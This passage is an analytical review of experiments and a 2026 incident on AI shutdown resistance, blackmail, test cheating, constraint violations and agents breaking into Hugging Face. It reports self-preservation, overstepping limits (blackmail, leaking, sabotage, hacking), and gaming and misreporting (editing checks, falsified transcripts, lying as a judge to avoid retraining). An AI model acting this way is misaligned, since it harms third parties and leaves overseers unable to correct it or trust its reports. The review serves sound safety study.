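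Gemini's chain of thought is further evidence for this. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. It also wondered whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle, in a third of the failures without the instruction and in 89 per cent of the much rarer failures with it. In the discussion below the post, one of the authors compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player would probably assume that the voice was part of the game.

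If Gemini really believed this, it misunderstood the constraint, much as Qwen did in the gridworld, and those episodes are weak evidence of what it does when it recognises one. But a model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave worse. Schlatter and colleagues point to Anthropic's blackmail experiments, in which models threatened with replacement acted to preserve themselves more often when they wrote that the situation was real.

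### Palisade's answer

Palisade had already tried to remove the ambiguity from its instructions, but some resistance to shutdown remained. Its researchers accepted that unclear instructions played a part but said that these "can't be the whole explanation", Live Science reported. They thought reinforcement learning had most likely taught some models to put completing tasks above carefully following instructions.

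Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the experiment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Its researchers took this as further evidence of how sensitive the models are to wording. That seems right, but calling Palisade's prompts "ambiguous" stretches the word. A person told to allow a shutdown even if their task was unfinished would have little doubt about what to do. Either the models fail to understand a plain sentence, or they understand it and give it too little weight.

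An experiment by a reader of Palisade's post supports the second possibility. The reader suspected that the models behave as though a hidden grader from their training were still scoring them, and rewrote the prompt to tell them how they would be scored. A model would earn points for the user's task unless it received notice of a shutdown, in which case only the shutdown would earn points. Under this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini did so once. The reader then added a line similar to Palisade's warning about never running again, and no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. The reader had tuned the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so their results are weaker evidence than o3's.

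The two sides largely agree on what caused the resistance. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed it came from a general wish to survive, and both they and Nanda attribute much of it to a drive to complete the task. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. Its replacement test couldn't have detected a preference too weak to override a clear instruction, and Palisade's "never run again" result is consistent with one, but the experiment is poorly suited to measuring it.

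### Why the dispute leaves the necessity question alone

If the models resisted shutdown in order to finish some maths problems, the case for reading the results as self-preservation is much weaker, but the claim that an AI system can be dangerous without hostility is no weaker. Neither explanation involves the model wanting to hurt anyone, and DeepMind's doesn't require it to care whether it continues to exist. DeepMind's researchers describe the risk as one of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm.

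The danger here was minor. At most, the models took an unauthorised action on a computer set up for the experiment, and only some arithmetic was at stake. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad gives this as his first reason for not treating the results as support for fears of catastrophe. He adds that they come from one study of one task, that clearer instructions weaken them, and that the problem "lies largely with a single model", Grok 4. The last point holds when the instruction to allow shutdown is in the user's message. It is less convincing when the instruction is in the system prompt, where Palisade found that o4-mini resisted 23.4 per cent of the time, or when there is no instruction and three models resist about nine times in ten.

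The results bear more directly on whether the three conditions are sufficient. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation, and that the model realises avoiding shutdown would help with its task but doesn't find this compelling enough to override an explicit instruction. The goal, the maths problems and the shutdown notice stay the same under the clarified prompt, yet resistance disappears. If the commenter is right, the prompt leaves the model's reason to avoid shutdown in place but gives more weight to allowing it, and the experiment would be a real example of the second coffee robot.

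Another possible reading is that the new instruction changes the model's goal. The model would then be trying above all to follow a procedure in which shutdown comes first, so preventing shutdown would no longer seem helpful. We can't tell from behaviour alone which reading is right. On either one, whether the system was dangerous depended on something besides its ability to notice that shutdown would interrupt its work.

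One of DeepMind's authors replied that the experiment shows only "narrow" instrumental reasoning, in which a model infers that shutdown would stop its current job. He was more worried about "general" self-preservation, which a model would carry from one job to the next. The commenter saw no important difference, since a system that works out anew in each job that staying on is useful will resist shutdown every time. The author thought the difference was decisive, because people can add a constraint to each job in plain language and tell the system that the constraint always comes first.

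They disagreed about how much such an instruction would prevent. The commenter expected that a model ordered to permit shutdown would still be free to do other unwanted things that help with its task, such as reporting its user to the government. The author conceded that a general reminder to obey the user's intent would probably not have stopped the model from avoiding shutdown, because the model didn't know what the user intended in such an odd situation. Omohundro had earlier raised a similar worry, that a revulsion against one act might not extend to similar acts. An instruction that names the constraint can work very well, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

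The goal of completing a task may not explain every refusal to allow a shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If so, a model might resist human control for a reason that resembles kindness.

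### Robots and coding agents in 2026

In February 2026 Palisade Research repeated the idea with a robot dog. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled the dog and had orders to patrol a room. The room contained a large red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", and the model could see through the robot's camera when a person pressed it. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to show that the physical robot behaved differently from the simulated one, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

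The largest test of newer models uses ordinary programming work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of coding agents partway through a job, inserted a request to stop, and observed what each of seven models did next. The jobs came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The main experiment tested each model on 50 jobs from each source, with six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

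The researchers also gave the models a way to check whether a request came from their authorised operator. An agent that ignores an unsigned message to stop may be right to do so, because the message could come from an attacker. With this check, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

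Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the request. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, verified one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, however, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so not every failure was defiance.

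The reasons models gave only partly fit the task-completion explanation. In 12 to 26 per cent of failures, depending on the source of the jobs, models said the task took priority. On Terminal-Bench they more often called the request suspicious, and on SWE-bench they gave no reason about half the time.

The timing of the interruption offers a better test, because an agent that is about to finish loses a nearly certain success if it is stopped, rather than only a chance of one. An agent that weighs its goal against the request should therefore resist more towards the end. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent at the start of the record to 1.2 per cent at the end. On Terminal-Bench it peaked near the middle and then fell, and SWE-chat showed no clear trend. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mostly because its suspicion of the request faded.

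When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5 per cent, Kimi's to 29.1 per cent and Fable 5's from zero to 23 per cent. They also hid shutdown requests in files that the agents read during their work, which the agents should have ignored. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of these 32 false requests and Grok 4.6 for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A stranger can therefore switch off an agent that obeys every request to stop.

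Grok 4 prevented shutdown in 93 per cent of Palisade's runs without an instruction, and Grok 4.6 disregarded at most 0.4 per cent of the requests it could verify in ShutdownMod, but the figures are not directly comparable because the tests differed. Palisade's models received notice of a shutdown that they could prevent, whereas ShutdownMod's received a direct request to stop and had no shutdown mechanism to tamper with. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request would count as fully compliant in ShutdownMod. Publicity may matter too, because developers can train against a famous test, and the judges whom Biyani and colleagues used identified most of the benchmark records as tests even before the request appeared.

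So these experiments don't establish whether the rates have risen or fallen. They show that the leading models of 2026 almost always stop when an operator they can identify tells them to. They also show that a language model controlling a robot that year sometimes prevented its own shutdown when nobody had told it not to.

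## Experiments that set a goal against a rule or a human decision

Palisade's models kept a computer running against orders, but this harmed no one. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) made a person the obstacle. It gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers the job of overseeing email at a fictional company. Each model played an assistant called Alex, which could read every message and send its own without approval.

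In the first scenario, Alex learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to shut it down and replace it later that day. It also learns that Kyle, who is married, is having an affair. Alex can accept the shutdown or threaten to reveal the affair. In the second scenario, Alex works for a military contractor, and someone apparently from a rival company messages it to ask for confidential blueprints.

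The researchers varied two pressures. To create a goal conflict, they told the model that its primary goal was to serve American interests, then had the company turn towards a global perspective. To create a threat, they had the emails announce the replacement. In the versions without a conflict, the model had no assigned goal and any replacement shared the company's priorities. In the versions without a threat, the emails made clear that nobody would replace the model. The rates come from 100 runs per model:

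| Pressure on the model | Harmful act | Median of 16 models | Lowest to highest | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat | Blackmail | 79% | 0–96% | 96% | 80% |
| Threat only | Blackmail | 31.5% | 0–86% | 86% | 0% |
| Goal conflict only | Leaking blueprints | 65% | 4–100% | 57% | 99% |
| Neither | Either act | 0% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

The last row bears most directly on the necessity question. Kyle's affair was still in the inbox, but no model blackmailed him when it had nothing to gain. The only harmful act was a single leak by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A model that aimed to hurt people would still have had a reason to use the affair. A hundred runs are too few to rule out a rate of 2 or 3 per cent, but hostility can't explain rates of 80 or 90 per cent.

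The third row shows that a model can do harm without trying to preserve itself. The emails guaranteed Alex's position, and the prompt made clear that a leak would not increase its influence at the company. We can't tell from the table which pressure is stronger, because the two rows with only one pressure involve different acts.

GPT-4.1's behaviour fits the coffee robot argument well. It accepted replacement when it had no assigned goal to lose, and blackmailed Kyle in 80 per cent of runs when it had one. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain, because it usually blackmailed him even when its successor would carry on the same work. In some chains of thought, models wrote that the successor might not really have the same priorities. In others, they called self-preservation critical or made up an ethical rule that permitted it. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes. If one of them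 was a desire to avoid replacement, the model had a goal that the scenario had not given it.

Anthropic also built a scenario in which Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and Alex can cancel the automatic call for help. The prompt forbids this unless the alarm is certainly false. Under both pressures, five of ten models cancelled the call in more than 80 per cent of runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never did. Anthropic called the set-up extremely contrived. It also excluded models that cancelled the call more than 1 per cent of the time when they had nothing to gain from Kyle's death, because it judged that they had misunderstood the scenario. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means this experiment can't show that models harm Kyle only when they have something to gain.

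### Prohibitions and other goals

Anthropic then told Claude Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. With both pressures present, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent and leaking from 96 to 75 per cent. As in the coffee robot example, the prohibitions added weight against pursuing the goal by harmful means, but often not enough to prevent it.

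The prohibitions did not specify whether they took priority over the assigned goal, and the shutdown experiments showed that this kind of ambiguity can matter a great deal. But it is a weaker excuse here, because an employee whose boss told her to serve American interests and not to blackmail anyone would not need to ask which instruction comes first.

Many of the models' chains of thought also described the act as wrong. xAI's Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" in its chain of thought, then chose it as the most effective option. The researchers had asked every model to deliberate before acting, so these chains of thought are unusually explicit, but they don't establish how a model reached its decision.

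The leak rate also depended heavily on the goal. The researchers removed the threat of replacement and gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals in turn, each at odds with the company's plans. It leaked the blueprints in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, 26 per cent when the goal was safe and responsible AI, and 2 per cent when the goal was to put ethical principles first. All eight goals led to some leaks. The inequality predicts a low rate for the ethical-principles goal, since leaking would itself count as a failure to achieve it.

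### Programming tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes clear what a model gains by breaking a rule, which can't be stated exactly in fictional office scenarios. It takes programming tasks that come with a written specification and a set of automatic checks, and alters the checks so that no correct program can pass. In one task, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered check requires 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification, leave the checks alone, and stop and explain if a check is wrong, so a model that passes has broken the rules.

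The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter puzzles. Each task comes in two versions, one with a single wrong answer and one with two checks that contradict each other. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong answer and 54 per cent of those with a contradiction. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with a wrong answer.

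Claude models mostly cheated by editing the checks, which the instructions explicitly forbade. OpenAI's models used more inventive methods. When a check required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, which defeated the check's purpose without changing it. This is a small example of Omohundro's worry that a system with an aversion to a single act will find another way to get the same result.

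Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the short puzzles than on realistic software tasks. When the LiveCodeBench checks contradicted each other, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under loose instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 to 54 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55 to 50 per cent.

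Giving models a legitimate way to stop worked better for some of them. Zhong and colleagues normally made the model keep working for a fixed number of turns and told it about each failed submission. When they let it flag the task for a human and stop, the cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for OpenAI's o3. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. For the OpenAI models at least, much of the cheating depended on having no legitimate alternative. The option may also have signalled that some tasks are faulty.

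More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which would be surprising if they cheated mainly because they were struggling with the task. One plausible reason is that a model has to understand a program fairly well before it can fake the right result.

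Anthropic's models from 2026 still cheat on tasks of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of published evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated at a rate of 37.5 per cent on impossible coding problems, and 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 per cent. These figures may come from different tasks than those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the results can't be compared directly.

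### Performance targets against safety rules

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on rules that protect people, whereas breaking a specification usually hurts nobody. Nearly half of the 40 scenarios in the benchmark, ODCV-Bench, involve healthcare or drug trials. In one, an agent manages trucks carrying vaccines, and its performance target is to deliver more than 98 per cent of them on time. Bad weather has delayed the trucks, and 38 of the 47 will be late if the drivers take their mandatory rest breaks. One agent invented rest records for every truck and turned off the sensors that monitor the drivers' fatigue.

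Each scenario has a *mandated* version, in which the user tells the agent it must ensure the target is met, and an *incentivised* version, in which the user only describes the target and why it matters. The incentivised version is a better test of the claim about danger, because an agent that cheats in the mandated version may just be obeying a bad order.

The first edition, in December 2025, covered 12 models. Between 1.3 and 71.4 per cent of their runs contained a violation, and nine of the models fell between 30 and 50 per cent. A later edition tested 12 models again, most of them from 2026, with a range of 0 to 62.8 per cent. Its results for five of them were:

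| Model | Violations, all runs | Violations, incentivised version | Violations the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | – |

For the last column, Li and colleagues showed each model a record of its own actions and asked it to judge them. Together, the models condemned 247 of their 298 violations, or 83 per cent. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not reveal this gap between what a model condemns and what it does. However, the models judged their actions afterwards and were given a scoring guide, so they may not have considered the ethics when they acted.

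Two of the scenarios show how much the setting can affect whether an agent violates a constraint to reach its goal. In both, the agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. Violations occurred in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5 per cent when it was for renewing a government research grant. The agents had almost the same possible actions and faced the same kind of obstacle. Perhaps they expected more scrutiny from a government funder, or had learned from their training text that people massage data for journals.

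Capability had no consistent effect. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the most capable models in the first edition and had the highest violation rate, while Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in the second. Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five cases and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok (from 40 to 62.8 per cent) and GPT (from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent) were clearly larger than chance would explain.

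The larger model was less safe in one family and safer in another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b committed violations in ten cases where the smaller gpt-oss-20b had behaved safely, and behaved safely in four where the smaller model had not. The larger model read the source code of its tools and found settings it could exploit, which the smaller one never looked for. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger model was safer in 13 cases and worse in one. A system with a better world model can find more ways around a rule, but whether it uses them depends on its training.

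A panel of four AI models assigned the scores, with no human check, and three of the four scored themselves slightly leniently. Li and colleagues removed each model from the panel when it was being tested. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### Contrived choices

Critics of the Anthropic study can point out that the researchers kept searching for blackmail until they found it. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, who led the work, described iterating through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The researchers also closed off the decent alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him.

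Anthropic replied that a forced choice lets researchers measure one kind of misbehaviour and compare it across models. It agreed that real work usually offers other options, and reported that models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when such ways were available. It also pointed out that the researchers had tuned the prompts only on two Claude models, yet most of the other models blackmailed too.

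That last point is a good answer to the charge that the prompts exploited a quirk of Claude, but it doesn't make 96 per cent an estimate of how often an email assistant would blackmail someone. A search through hundreds of prompts for the worst behaviour is almost bound to produce a high number. The study is strong evidence that these models could do serious harm without hostility when nothing else would serve their goal, but we can learn little from it about how often they would be in that position. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving GPT-5 a way out cut its cheating by five sixths, which suggests that the lack of alternatives matters a great deal.

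The prompts may also have suggested the act. Anthropic raised this problem itself and called it a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage should go off. In a short set of emails, an affair looks like something the reader is supposed to use. ODCV-Bench is open to the same criticism because its truck scenario includes an explicit statement to the agent that the compliance check tests only whether rest records exist, not whether they are authentic.

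The control runs partly address this objection, because they also included the affair and no model used it. But an affair and a threat together make a more complete plot than an affair alone. Models learn from much fiction in which a machine facing shutdown turns on its makers, and Alex's situation resembles the start of such a story. If the model was only continuing the story, the experiment provides little evidence about instrumental reasoning.

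GPT-4.1's results are evidence against imitation as a full explanation. Both of its blackmail conditions included the familiar story of a machine learning that people are about to shut it down, but it blackmailed Kyle only when it also had a goal that the shutdown would defeat. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 86 per cent without such a goal fits imitation much better. Imitation may explain the behaviour of only some models.

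The behaviour would still be unsafe if the model were only imitating an evil AI. The Next Web (2026) remarked that saying an AI was only playing an evil AI does little to distinguish it from one. If the email account had been real, Kyle would have received the threat whether the model was reasoning or acting out a part. Imitation matters more to the question of whether the three conditions are sufficient, because it would mean that something else had produced the harm.

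### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic also tried to find out whether a model that can tell a test from real use acts on the difference. In a version of the blackmail scenario with the threat of replacement, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting. They ran this 500 times:

| What Claude Opus 4 wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
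|---|---|---|
| That it was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| That the situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |

In the remaining 13.8 per cent of runs it did not commit itself. Anthropic concluded that its experiments might underestimate how often models would misbehave in a real company. It also noted that the high rates in the original scenario, where the model was not asked to consider whether the situation was real, are closer to those in the second row. Without that prompt, the model may assume that it is.

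The comparison is weaker than it looks because the model's own statements, rather than the researchers, determined which runs counted as real. Something in a particular run might have made the model both treat the scenario as real and become more likely to choose blackmail. The model's statements also might not reflect what it represented internally, and Anthropic says it can't be sure of any of these conclusions for that reason.

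A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as a result. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces the conditions of the July break-in at Hugging Face with other models. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities, which encouraged it to try creative hacks outside its permitted scope. Believing that its honesty is being tested gives a model a reason to behave well, but if it thinks it is solving a puzzle, it may treat a rule as part of the puzzle. The researchers doubt that such suspicions are the main cause of what they saw. They add that OpenAI's own agents had correctly recognised a well-known public test during the real break-in, in which they attacked computers belonging to somebody else.

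*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out the two usual ways to measure a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers can count how often the model mentions a test unprompted, or ask it to tell tests from records of real use. The first measure can miss a model that notices a test but doesn't mention it. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the passage of its safety report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell them from real use without saying so. A low count therefore doesn't guarantee that a good test result will carry over to real use.

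### The models of 2026

The newest models do very well on the original blackmail test. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero for blackmail. In June, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several developers. All of them clearly refused to leak the documents. A length limit cut off some answers in the blackmail scenario, but in the text they did produce, the models refused every time.

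By then the scenarios were famous, and developers had trained against them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* warns that training on prompts very similar to the test can reduce blackmail without improving behaviour on other alignment tests. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public scenarios.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, a coding agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of its own states. The project leader has overruled the agent, restricted its right to post messages, and scheduled the experiment for that night. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. For example, it replaced the key data with zeros so that the experiment appeared to succeed but changed nothing.

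Ten of the other eleven models never sabotaged the experiment secretly, but many interfered openly by putting the job on hold and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, while Grok 4.3 interfered in only three. The agents were trying to protect another AI model from what they saw as harm, a motive close to the opposite of hostility, but they still overrode a human decision that was not theirs to make.

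Gemini's output also raised the possibility of a test more often than any other model's, in 12 of the 20 runs. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspicion made any difference. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly on Gemini, and they caution that the other models' low rates may only mean that nobody has found the version that would trigger the same behaviour in them.

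Their most informative experiment is much simpler. They asked a model to act as a judge and label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help run a mass surveillance system. The correct label is "non-compliant". In one condition, they told the judge that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way. In another, they reversed the rule, so that the false label "compliant" would lead to training against the refusals.

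Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label 74.4 per cent of the time when doing so would protect the refusals, and 3.3 per cent of the time when it would discourage them. For Claude Mythos Preview the rates were 85.6 and 16.7 per cent. The transcripts and the labelling rule were the same in both conditions and only the effect of lying changed, so the models' predictions of that effect must have caused much of the lying. This is much better evidence of instrumental reasoning than a chain of thought, and imitation of stories about shutdown can't easily explain it. Each model, acting as judge, had a goal, predicted what its label would lead to, and broke the labelling rule when it conflicted with that goal.

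Models from other developers gave the false label in roughly 1 to 14 per cent of cases when it would protect the refusals. The researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about, so these rates don't mean that the other models are more honest in general.

### What obedient models show

A model that understands the conflict, sees that breaking the rule would help, and obeys anyway is a real version of the second coffee robot. It meets all three conditions, so they are not enough to make a system dangerous. But a good score does not prove that a model reasoned this way. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of zero on the main blackmail test might mean that it rejected the idea or that it never had it. A small addition to the prompt raised the rate to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 ODCV-Bench scenarios, but it may have recognised the benchmark as a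 test. Even if it didn't, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent per scenario.

The labelling experiment is a clearer case. Lynch and colleagues repeated it with a stricter definition, under which a model that refuses is non-compliant even if its reasons are ethical. They still told the judge that the honest label would train future models out of such refusals. The stricter definition was enough to make Claude Opus 4.8 give the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time. The same model had usually lied under the vaguer definition, when it saw the same transcripts and was told of the same consequence, so it almost certainly understood what a false label would achieve.

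Claude Mythos Preview responded differently to the stricter definition. It gave the false label in only 6.7 per cent of cases, but in 75.6 per cent it returned no valid label. Mostly this was because it refused to give one, which avoided both lying for its goal and helping to defeat it. When the researchers went back to the vaguer definition and added an official option to decline, the Claude judges mostly took it. Claude Opus 4.8 still gave the false label 16.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 26.7 per cent, although the rules allowed them to decline.

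## Unauthorised actions observed in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, several hundred of the agents under test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed the conflict that led to the attack, and the target was a real company rather than a fictional character like Kyle.

OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

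### The task and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agent was told that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It also turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

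ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw is real but gives an attacker no way to reach the flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent given an impossible task could pass only by cheating, as in ImpossibleBench.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

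The main attack began on 11 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for several of its internal systems. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

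These unauthorised actions were far larger in scale than editing a shutdown script. They injured no one, but unlike any of the experiments, they had a real victim.

Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with the same instructions but a task they could complete mostly didn't need the board. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because agents stop once they solve their task, so those that can't solve it have more time to find the board.

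In similar but smaller incidents during training, agents had already looked for ways round constraints that blocked their tasks. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked online files, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get online and failed. On 12 May another agent, which needed a file it couldn't reach, left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

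### A grader that nobody was running

In July the decisive obstacle was a second check that the agents expected but that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without hacking the target software, and they could have submitted those flags for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way.

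The instructions stated the rule, but the agents only imagined that it was enforced. Their response suggests that the imagined enforcement affected them more than the rule itself. They had already broken the rule when they worked out the flags, and they spent the following days trying to get past the check. If they had given the rule itself much weight, they would have reported that the task was impossible. The rule mattered to them mostly for how it would affect their score. In terms of the earlier inequality, it lowered their estimated chance of success but added little to the competing weight.

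Agents called any agent that had seen its flag too early "poisoned", because they thought the grader would look for the flag's first appearance in the record. They organised large projects to solve this imaginary problem. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, some tried to tamper with the grading, and others tried to alter their own records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, because agents hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there that might reveal how the grader worked.

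OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame". Metagaming is reasoning about how a test or training process will assign scores, in order to score higher. Many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, and these continued attacks could not have improved their scores.

So the world model that the argument requires can be wrong about some things. These agents' world model was good enough for them to break into a company, but it was wrong about the one fact that made breaking in seem worthwhile. Ensuring that no constraint obstructs a system is therefore not enough to keep it safe, because its world model must also be correct about the absence of constraints.

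The attempts to alter records show how a false belief about a grader can damage real supervision. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the records of what they did and wrote. About 7 per cent managed it on a small scale, making the transcript differ from what had happened. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic grader, not people. But people rely on the same records, so an agent that falsifies them to pass a test weakens human oversight even if it never considered oversight.

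### Looking for answers or for the grader

The two accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI's technical report stresses that they were trying to cheat by "finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each agent gave:

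| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the target software | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have given both of the first two reasons, so the accounts differ less than they appear to. When the AI system had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

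Their account fits the agents' behaviour better, because agents that already had their flags would have had no reason to go on if they had only been after answers. Studying the grader is also much closer than stealing answers to the case of the coffee robot disabling its off switch, since the agent is trying to defeat the means by which people check its work.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something useful. One of the main coordinators wrote that even if other agents' attempts had all failed, their logs "could have novel exploration". Two thirds of the 100 agents mentioned a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. This resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since access to computers is useful for many purposes and an agent can gain it before knowing how it will use it.

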